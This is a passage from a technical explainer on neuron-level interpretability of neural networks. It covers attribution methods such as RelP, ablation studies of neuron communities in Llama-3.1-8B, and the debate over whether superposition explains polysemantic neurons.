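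The accuracy depends on the number and placement of the points. Arora and colleagues used ten steps and measured the slope at the end of each, which would give 0.432 in this example. Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. The result also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 4 instead of 0, the attribution is only 0.011, which is also correct because the output barely changes between 4 and 5.

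### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the single backward pass but treats some quantities in the transformer's nonlinear parts as constants. For example, SiLU is zσ(z), and RelP holds σ(z) fixed at its current value. At z = −1, SiLU outputs −0.269, so setting z to 0 changes the output by 0.269. The true slope at z = −1 is 0.072, so the ordinary estimate is about a quarter of the right size. With σ(z) fixed, the slope is 0.269 and the estimate is exact.

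Normalisation causes a similar problem. In the earlier simplified example, the residual stream (4, 3, 0) has length 5, and a token with unembedding vector (10, 0, 0) gets a logit of 10 × 4/5 = 8. The gradients for the first two coordinates are 0.72 and −0.96. Multiplied by 4 and 3, they give 2.88 and −2.88, which add up to zero. This happens for any stream, because scaling the whole stream up doesn't change the normalised result. RelP holds the length fixed at 5, so it attributes all 8 of the logit to the first coordinate and none to the second.

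A gated neuron multiplies two sums, and ordinary gradients count the product twice. With a gate sum of 3 and an up sum of 2, the activation is 5.72. If σ of the gate sum is held fixed, the gate and up sums each get an attribution of 5.72, for a total of 11.44. RelP halves both attributions, and Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule the attributions add up correctly through the gated layers.

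Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences such as "After Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the model should answer "Anna". They used 100 pairs of prompts with the names swapped, and compared estimates from RelP and from ordinary gradients with the real effects measured by activation patching. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention layers. These figures are for whole layers, and estimates for single neurons could be less accurate.

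Holding quantities fixed also hides the effect of any neuron that works by changing them. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied lower a model's confidence by lengthening the residual stream before the final normalisation. If the length is fixed, attribution gives these neurons almost no credit for this. RelP fixes the attention weights too, so it gives almost none to neurons that change which words the model attends to. Attribution is therefore best used to choose candidates, which researchers can then ablate in the unmodified model.

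### Whether selective units matter more

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to check a common assumption, that the units most worth studying are those that respond to one class of image. They measured each unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then removed units one at a time from three networks and recorded how much the loss rose.

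In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. A larger network trained on ImageNet also showed no sign that selective units mattered more. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

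This is good evidence against using class selectivity to measure importance, but much weaker evidence about whether readable neurons matter. A unit that detects vertical edges can have a clear meaning and be essential to the network without favouring any class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for such features.

Their test also removed units one at a time, so it could miss the importance of selective units that compensate for each other's removal. Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed the result for single units in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, but selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they removed many units together.

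Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablating a unit shows how a trained network behaves without it, but not whether the network needed to learn a selective unit at all. They instead added a term to the loss that raises or lowers selectivity during training. Later work with this method found that raising selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while lowering it made them more robust to natural corruptions of the image. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs, which ablating a finished network can't reveal.

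### Subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons

The usual objection to studying language models through their neurons was that a single task involves too many of them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the components behind subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M. About 100 features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) accounted for most of the performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. This matched earlier work.

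Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons treated the wrong numbers as neurons. Earlier work used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the down projection (the matrix of outgoing vectors), instead of the activations before it. A neuron's outgoing vector generally has nonzero values in thousands of output coordinates, so preserving its contribution requires keeping nearly all of those coordinates, but only one activation.

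The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to "The secretaries near the cars". The model had to prefer the verb form that agreed with the subject. For each kind, they ranked the components by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the top k, set the other components of the same type to their average values, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

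The hundredfold advantage of activations over MLP outputs came from ranking the components with integrated gradients. With that ranking, SAE features still did somewhat better than neurons. Ranking with RelP instead closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also needed one backward pass instead of ten.

The main pattern held when the researchers ranked neurons without paired sentences, when they used zero ablation, and in two Gemma 2 models. Wider SAEs didn't do much better. The comparison depends on the available SAEs, and better ones might need fewer features. But SAEs introduce error because they reproduce a model's activations imperfectly, and using the model's own neurons avoids this.

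The figure of 200 counts a neuron once for each word position where it matters. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at three positions. Its automatic label for positive activations is about the token "podem", a Portuguese word for "can", which alone would not suggest a role in agreement. Arora and colleagues found from its top examples that its negative activations respond to plural subjects in English, and that its positive ones seem to respond, less cleanly, to plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

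A small set of neurons can still be connected in complicated ways. When the researchers kept only the most important connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

The researchers also traced questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. Attribution identified 257 neurons for this question, and the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. The exception was the group for the general concept of a state.

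A single neuron can sometimes have a large effect by itself. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 has a negative activation on the word "is" in text about state capitals. By rescaling this activation, researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a small group of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for several tasks. To answer a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in an ordinary sum, and later layers convert 14 into February.

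The researchers trained a search for the part of the residual stream that carries the sum just after layer 18. For each neuron in that layer, they projected the outgoing vector onto this part and divided the projection's length by the vector's full length. Only 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, had a ratio above 0.4 for addition. The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, after different interventions:

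| Task | No change | 28 neurons at zero | All others in layer 18 at zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition up to 100 + 100 | 95 | 24 | 86 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 20 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 15 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 16 | 4 |

Reversing the signs of the activations did more damage than setting them to zero. The activations of these gated neurons alternate between positive and negative as the sum increases, so reversing a sign adds evidence for a wrong answer rather than just removing evidence for the right one.

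Each neuron's activation repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the period-2 neurons indicate that the answer is even, and the period-10 neurons indicate that it ends in 2. Neurons with the same period combine, so a single neuron rarely determines the sum. When the researchers removed only the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers on either side of it, which are odd when the answer is even.

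In all these tests the other 31 layers ran normally, so the 28 neurons are sufficient only within layer 18. The list is probably incomplete even for that layer. When only those 28 neurons ran in layer 18, most of the new addition mistakes were on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the search missed some neurons with long periods. Feucht and colleagues also don't explain how later layers turn 14 into February, and didn't test subtraction or other models.

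### Searching ten million prompts

Researchers picked the agreement and addition tasks in advance, perhaps because they expected a tidy answer. Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses together on ordinary text, without choosing a task first. They call these groups communities.

The researchers took ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they multiplied every neuron's activation at the last token by the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction with respect to that activation. They recorded the five neurons in each layer with the largest absolute values, then linked two neurons in a graph if they appeared together much more often than chance would predict. If two neurons each appear on 1% of prompts, chance predicts about 1,000 joint appearances, and a link would require roughly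 1,250.

A standard algorithm divided this graph into communities of tightly linked neurons. The researchers ran it at six levels of detail, because one level might merge groups that another separates, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

This procedure uses the plain gradient, so it can miss saturated neurons. As a check, Shilov and colleagues looked for Feucht and colleagues' neurons among the 40 in layer 18 with the highest average attribution. They found 17 of the 28 addition neurons on addition prompts, and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons on weekday prompts.

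The researchers then tested the communities by ablation on another ten million prompts. To count as explaining a prompt, a community had to pass three tests within the same set of layers:

- Removing the community gives a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing all other MLP neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, gives a KL of at most 0.2.
- Removing the community as well, so that only the always-on neurons remain, gives a KL of at least 0.7.

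The last test is needed because any group would look sufficient in layers that don't affect the prediction.

### Six neurons for "an" before a vowel

One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. It has six neurons in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential", but without the community it predicts "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the six neurons on 8,000 random prompts ending in the article "an":

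| MLP neurons removed | Median KL | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All in the six layers except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All in the six layers except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, so the model can do without nearly all of them on these prompts. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. A few predictions survived removal of the community, mostly in set phrases such as "to give you an example".

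To see how the six work together, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests, removed the other neurons in those layers except the always-on ones, and tried all 64 combinations of the six:

| Community neurons still running | Average KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only neuron 11888 in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except neuron 11888 and neuron 3846 in layer 5 | 0.65 |
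| All except these two and neuron 14182 in layer 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 can produce most of the group's effect on "an" by itself, yet removing it from the full group of six changes almost nothing. A researcher who removed only this neuron would conclude that it is irrelevant to "an", and would conclude the same about each of the other five if they were removed one at a time. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

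Other communities have no such backup. One community of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing only neuron 6134 in layer 23 raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore have to measure redundancy separately for each behaviour.

### Coverage and the unexplained prompts

Across all levels of detail, communities explained 10.3% of the new prompts in at least one layer. One community explained at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Communities limited to 16 neurons still explained 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer.

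As a baseline, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which keeps the sizes and layers the same but breaks up the groups. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the shuffled communities covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. The grouping clearly matters, but 3% is not negligible. Some shuffled communities may have passed because they happened to include one neuron that was critical by itself, like the one in the copying group.

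The 10.3% includes prompts for which the community accounts for only one layer's contribution and all the other layers remain unexplained. The behaviours are also mostly simple. According to labels written by a language model, 42% of the communities involved common phrases such as "each other", another 20% mainly suppressed a particular word, and under 4% involved retrieval or computation.

The other 89.7% of prompts may be unexplained because the model spreads the work over too many neurons, or because the method missed the right groups. Shilov and colleagues can't tell which, and they say 10.3% is not an upper limit. The search data may have contained too few examples of a behaviour, or the attribution may have ranked the wrong neurons highly. The algorithm also put each neuron in only one community at each level of detail, so it could split up groups that share a neuron.

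The method also looks only at the last token of the prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they appear, while others add them at the equals sign. The search could find the neurons at the equals sign but would miss the ones before it.

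## Explaining why a neuron responds to unrelated things

Ablation can show that a model depends on a neuron, but not why one neuron would respond to unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual reading, given in AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, is that cats and cars, as far as anyone can tell, share no underlying feature that the neuron could be detecting, and it came to respond to both by chance.

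For several years the leading explanation was superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. If that is right, researchers have to separate the features in a network's activations before they can read them, usually by training a second network. If neurons respond to unrelated things for more ordinary reasons, researchers may be able to read most neurons directly, or fix whatever made the others unreadable. Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition and now argues that this evidence was misread.

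### The car and the dog neurons

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah traced a circuit, a group of connected neurons that compute something together, in InceptionV1, and published it with colleagues in the 2020 article *Zoom In*. One layer contained a neuron that detected cars. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing the car signal across the dog neurons, in a combination from which later neurons could recover it.

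For example, suppose three neurons detect dogs facing left, right and forward. A dog gives one of them an activation of 2, while a car gives all three an activation of 1. A later neuron that computes ReLU(a + b + c − 2) then outputs 0 for a dog in any of the three poses and 1 for a car. The network therefore doesn't need a separate car neuron alongside the three dog neurons, but each dog neuron also fires on cars.

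### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so it is hard to check whether they outnumber its neurons. Elhage and colleagues got around this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by inventing the features. Each input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the original:

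x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between these directions, so they measure how much one feature leaks into the reading of another, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Training minimises the squared difference between x′ and x, with more weight on features the researchers designated as important.

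Without the ReLU, such a network can at best represent as many features as it has dimensions, ignoring the rest. Adding the ReLU lets it represent more if the features are sparse.

With five equally important features and two dimensions, the trained directions form a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If they have length 1, each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself, cos 72° = 0.309 with its two neighbours, and cos 144° = −0.809 with the other two. A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the leakage from one neighbour. When only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, its reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. The readings for its two neighbours are 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and those for the other two are −0.809 − 0.309 = −1.118, which the ReLU turns into 0.

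Trouble starts when several features are on at once:

| Features on | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, features 1 and 3 each get 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, so the ReLU sets both to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.309 from each side, minus the bias, so it appears in the output even though it is off. If feature 1 were a cat, feature 2 a teapot and feature 3 a car, this network would output a faint teapot when given a picture of a cat and a car.

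The bias also erases any feature that is active alone with a value below 0.309. Trained networks partly make up for the bias by using longer directions. If each direction is 1.2 times as long and the bias is −0.447, the output for a single active feature with a value of 1 is 1 again.

### Why rare features can share

Whether the pentagon is worth its errors depends on how often features occur together. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always output the average value for the other three. If features are either 0 or 1 and independent, the average squared errors, added up over the five features, are as follows:

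| Chance that each feature is on | Share of non-empty inputs with only one feature on | Error with the pentagon | Error with two separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 16% | 1.47 | 0.75 |

The pentagon does much better than the alternative when features are rare and much worse when they are common. In this example, the switch happens when each feature has between a 25% and 30% chance of appearing.

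The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved in much the same way. When features were common, the networks represented only the most important ones. As features became rarer, the networks first represented them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so that two features shared one dimension, and then in other geometric arrangements. The changes between arrangements were abrupt.

In these models, which features interfere depends on how often they occur together. Features that often occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room. If there isn't, the network puts them side by side, like features 1 and 2 in the pentagon, where the interference does little harm. Features that never occur together tend to end up where they interfere, because that interference rarely causes errors. Superposition therefore predicts that a mixed neuron will combine things that seldom appear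 together, and cat faces and car fronts fit that prediction well.

### Storing features and computing with them

No nonlinearity acts on the pentagon's two dimensions, so they are not neurons in the sense used for MLP layers. Rotating the whole pentagon leaves the output unchanged. The residual stream has the same symmetry, so the toy model is a reasonable picture of it, but the model doesn't show that MLP neurons share features.

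Elhage and colleagues addressed this by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). In a model with ten features and five neurons, many features then aligned with individual neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, some neurons represented several, and a single model could contain both kinds of neuron. But the task did not need a hidden ReLU, since the network only had to copy its input. When the researchers allowed a bias in the hidden layer, the network learned to keep its neurons positive, so the ReLU changed nothing. The small models were also hard to train, and the researchers show the best of 1,000 attempts for each setting.

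A fairer test gives the neurons something to compute. Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value, which takes two ReLU neurons per feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −3 this gives 0 + 3 = 3. They report that networks can compute absolute values for features in superposition, and suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger ones whose neurons rarely fire. They add that it is very unclear how far the toy results generalise.

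Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni proposed other models of computation in superposition in 2024, based on small logical operations. For instance, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 if two on/off features are both on, and 0 otherwise. There are 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 features, so a network that had to compute many such combinations could quickly run out of neurons unless the combinations shared them.

Training doesn't necessarily find every solution that a network could benefit from. A toy model called Compressed Computation appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and its loss was lower than it would have been if it had computed 50 of the functions separately. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to an oversight in the set-up. The model's residual stream mixed its inputs slightly, which changed the task from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x)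 plus a weighted mixture of the inputs. The neurons had specialised in the mixture. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. This doesn't rule out computation in superposition, but it removes one of the more striking examples and is a good reason to check what a toy model has learned before drawing conclusions about language models.

### Other routes to a mixed neuron

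A neuron can look mixed even if the network has more neurons than features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of multiplying two numbers, which a layer can do through the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A network can compute the product xy as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. With x = 3 and y = 2, this is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. ReLU neurons can approximate each square with a series of straight pieces, so every neuron takes either x + y or x − y as its input. One neuron might compute ReLU(x + y − 3), which fires on both (4, 0) and (0, 4). A researcher who varied x and y separately would report that the neuron responds to two unrelated things. Because there are only two features here, changing the axes to x + y and x − y separates them completely. No change of axes can do that when there are more features than dimensions.

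Training is also less likely to give rare features their own neurons. If two features occur together once in 10,000 inputs, sharing a neuron rarely causes errors, and the gradient that would separate them may be smaller than the random noise in training. The features can therefore end up sharing a neuron even when the network has enough neurons to separate them.

Another possibility is that the network uses a code in which single directions don't have fixed meanings. Three on/off neurons can label eight items in binary, with each neuron firing for four of them. If the numbering is arbitrary, a neuron's four items have no common theme to find. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that extreme versions of this code are too delicate to emerge from ordinary training, because they often need extremely precise weights.

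Milder nonlinear codes are more plausible. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that pushes a language model towards four tasks, depending on how strongly it is added, and found two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. If neurons worked like this, an activation of 2 and an activation of 8 could mean different things. But Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so the experiment shows more about what models can do with an unusual input to the residual stream than about how they encode ordinary text.

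Finally, two features may share a neuron by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues argue in *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023) that this can happen even when the network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. At the random start of training, a neuron may by chance respond slightly to two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both responses instead of removing one. Suppose each of 100 features settles on one of 1,000 neurons at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so we expect about five pairs to share a neuron even though at least 900 neurons remain unused. Lecomte and colleagues present this as a cause in addition to superposition, and both could operate in the same network.

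### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's October 2026 essay proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from the way neurons grow during training. A neuron starts with one trigger, extends to something close to it, and then to something close to that. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. In one example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, because they are connected only through "diy".

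The idea first appeared in 2021 in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, which Cammarata co-wrote before he had watched neurons develop over training. He has since done so and reports seeing the pattern everywhere he has looked. He retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find, and he says they had spread to neighbouring concepts instead of picking up arbitrary ones.

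Some triggers also look unrelated because of the tools used to study neurons. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron for the Titanic that seemed to respond to unrelated text as well. In those cases, the next word was often "boat". The tool used only the preceding words as context, which hid the connection.

Storing a car feature in dog neurons is useful only if a later neuron retrieves it, as the neuron ReLU(a + b + c − 2) does in the example. Cammarata now says that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination, and he attributes the car circuit's connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. The circuit was the only one of its kind that he and Olah showed, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

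If he is right about the missing reader, the circuit is no longer evidence for superposition. The shortage of other examples is harder to interpret, because after 2022 many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and comparatively few kept tracing circuits between neurons. We don't know how many such circuits a thorough search would find.

### Retraining InceptionV1

The essay's most substantial evidence comes from a set of new networks. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this mainly to architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and partly to weak interpretability tools. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, adding ordinary improvements that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were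 then easy to interpret.

This is hard to explain by a simple shortage of neurons, because the new version had no more neurons than the old one. But it doesn't rule out superposition, since a better architecture may relieve the shortage by using its layers more efficiently.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. This result bears more directly on the dispute, because superposition predicts that a smaller network will combine unrelated features if they are rare enough.

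It may still not carry over to language models. An image classifier can rely largely on features that appear in many pictures, such as edges, fur and wheels. A language model must also handle a huge number of names, phrases and facts that it rarely sees, and the toy model predicts superposition for rare features like these. Cammarata believes that language models are similar to image classifiers, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function.

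However, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found contrary evidence by applying sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the original InceptionV1, where many neurons detect curves at particular angles. It reports additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the known set and are not apparent in any single neuron. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into more readable parts. Features that don't line up with neurons therefore seem to exist even in the part of the network that researchers considered easiest to read. This could be superposition, or it could be like the multiplication example, where a change of axes would be enough.

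A weakness of recursive generalisation is that a chain of small steps can connect almost anything. Cat faces and car fronts both have two round, shiny things on either side of a central shape. Someone who expects a connection could accept this resemblance as the explanation, although nothing shows that the neuron responds to it. Tigges and colleagues, whose paper accompanies Cammarata's essay, mention a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. The two words share an ending, and Colorado also has tornadoes. Either link seems a plausible explanation, but both might be wrong. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

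The November 2026 reply by inneratom-ai measures how many neurons a model needs for each token as models get larger. This doesn't settle the matter, because a model could need very many neurons that each have one meaning, or a few that each have several.

### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its MLP neurons. The debate often treats superposition instead as something a whole model either has or lacks. Her claim covers networks at or close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

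One of her reasons is that the stream needs much more compression than a single layer does. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the neurons of all layers add their results to one stream of 4,096 coordinates, so there are 112 neurons per coordinate. A single layer has more room than the stream, with 3.5 neurons for every stream coordinate.

Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. For example, two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 40 features are active in the stream, their total interference is roughly √40 × 0.016, or 0.1, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. A neuron with a threshold of 0.5 filters out this noise and still responds to a real feature with a strength of 1. But if neurons also shared features, each firing would add evidence for several features to the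 stream at once, with no threshold after the neuron's activation to filter out the wrong ones.

Extra neurons could correct such errors, but Linsefors doubts that they would be worth adding. They would use up some of the capacity that sharing was supposed to save.

Her remaining reason comes from VPD, a method developed by researchers at the company Goodfire that splits a language model's weights into subcomponents. By its count, the MLP layers have fewer active subcomponents than neurons. If neurons were carrying out many more computations than their number, we would expect more subcomponents than neurons. However, the count depends on the method's accuracy, and rare computations are both the easiest to miss and the most likely to share neurons.

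Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, which also favours Linsefors's explanation. If a neuron stood for both cats and cars, its single outgoing vector would add the same mixture of the two whichever one was present, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted half.

### More facts than neurons

Linsefors addresses the objection that language models seem to know far more facts than they have neurons. This is less of a problem than it looks, because each neuron has thousands of weights. Choosing one of F possible answers takes log₂F bits, so storing F such facts takes about F log₂F bits, or about 10,000 bits for 1,000 facts. A gated neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has three weight vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 12,288 weights. If each weight stored one bit, a neuron would have room for more than 1,200 facts.

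This concerns capacity, not how the facts are arranged. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the weights of an MLP layer directly from a list of facts, without any training. The layer stores the facts at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. In a Hebbian memory, every stored association adds its own contribution to the same weights, so no neuron belongs to one fact. These layers work for factual recall inside transformer blocks, which counts somewhat against the argument from noise, since heavily shared storage in an MLP can be accurate enough to use. But Garcia and colleagues built the layers by formula, and gradient descent may arrange facts differently.

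A group of readable neurons can also store more facts than it has neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each stand for a country and 10 for a relation such as "capital" or "currency". The neuron for France promotes "Paris", "euro" and other words connected with France, and the neuron for "capital" promotes the names of capitals. Both promote "Paris", so it becomes the answer. In this way 110 neurons can store 1,000 facts, each spread over two neurons that have one meaning apiece. This would fit Shone and Dunlap's finding that the neurons behind a fact generally stand for concepts related to it.

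Other researchers still treated neurons as polysemantic, or responsive to unrelated things, in 2026. *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, a conference abstract, starts from the hypothesis that superposition causes polysemantic neurons and studies toy models with tools from physics. Turner, Wu and Batson described the neuron basis as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), two months before Cammarata's essay. They described superposition as a way for models to fit in more circuits.

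They are mainly concerned, though, with the connections between components. Even if researchers found a perfect list of features, those features would still communicate through the narrow residual stream. In the pentagon, each feature has a connection of 0.309 to its neighbours that does nothing useful and exists only because there wasn't enough room. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights and trained a one-layer transformer to study them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had already seen many connections that went unused across millions of tokens because the two features never fired together. Such interference is compatible with Linsefors's view, and it would make weights misleading to read even if every neuron had a single meaning.

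### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about which things share a neuron and what would pull them apart:

| Explanation | What shares a neuron | What should separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | rare things that seldom occur together, related or not | more neurons |
| Features not aligned with neurons | parts of the same calculation | a change of axes |
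| Accidents of training | chance pairs | a different random start |
| Architectural faults | more than the layer can handle well | a better architecture of the same size |
| Recursive generalisation | things linked by a chain of small steps | more neurons, which split the chain into specific concepts |

Shrinking a network tests superposition against recursive generalisation better than enlarging it, because both predict that neurons in a larger network will become more specific. Superposition predicts that neurons in a smaller network will each respond to more unrelated things, whereas Cammarata expects broader but still coherent categories. He has reported this result for image models. To repeat the test on language models, researchers would need models of several sizes trained on the same data. They should hide each neuron's source model from the people or programs judging whether two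 triggers are related. They should also include random pairs of triggers, because a lenient judge will find a link in nearly any pair.

Recursive generalisation also predicts that the neuron will start responding to "diy" after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Researchers can test this kind of prediction by saving copies of a model during training, writing down the expected chain from an early copy, and checking whether later copies follow it. If unrelated triggers are present together from the beginning, they are more likely to be an accident of the random starting weights. Training again from different starting weights would help to confirm this, because accidental pairs should change. Pairs due to superposition should recur more often than chance, since which features share a neuron depends partly on which ones occur together in the data.

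The most convincing evidence for superposition in MLP neurons would be a later neuron that combines several mixed neurons so that one feature comes through and the others cancel, as in ReLU(a + b + c − 2). Cammarata says the car circuit lacks this. Researchers would also have to show that the model uses such a neuron. In the ReLU example, they could lower the activation of each dog neuron from 1 to 0.6, which would bring the sum to 1.8 and switch the later neuron off. If the model then stopped recognising cars but still recognised dogs, the dog neurons would have been storing the car. Concentrating the same total activation in one dog neuron, which changes (1, 1, 1) to (3, 0, 0), would be a bad test because the later neuron would still output 1. One such circuit would show that superposition can happen in a trained network, but showing that it explains most mixed neurons would take many circuits,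 in language models as well as image models.

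## Counting how many neurons have one main job

Published estimates of the share of neurons in a language model that have one clear meaning range from about 2% to about 90%. Models and tools improved between the two, but the estimates also measure different things.

The low figure comes from GPT-4's 2023 descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a short description captured more than half of the variance in activation (a correlation above about 0.71) for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. The figure includes only neurons that GPT-4 could describe well enough to predict their activation, so it can miss neurons that have one clear job.

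### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The high figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, from which Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He contrasts the 90% estimate with the 1.7% and with a 2023 study of a one-layer model, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

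Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on how often the unclear poles belong to the same neuron. Many of those neurons will have different jobs at their two poles.

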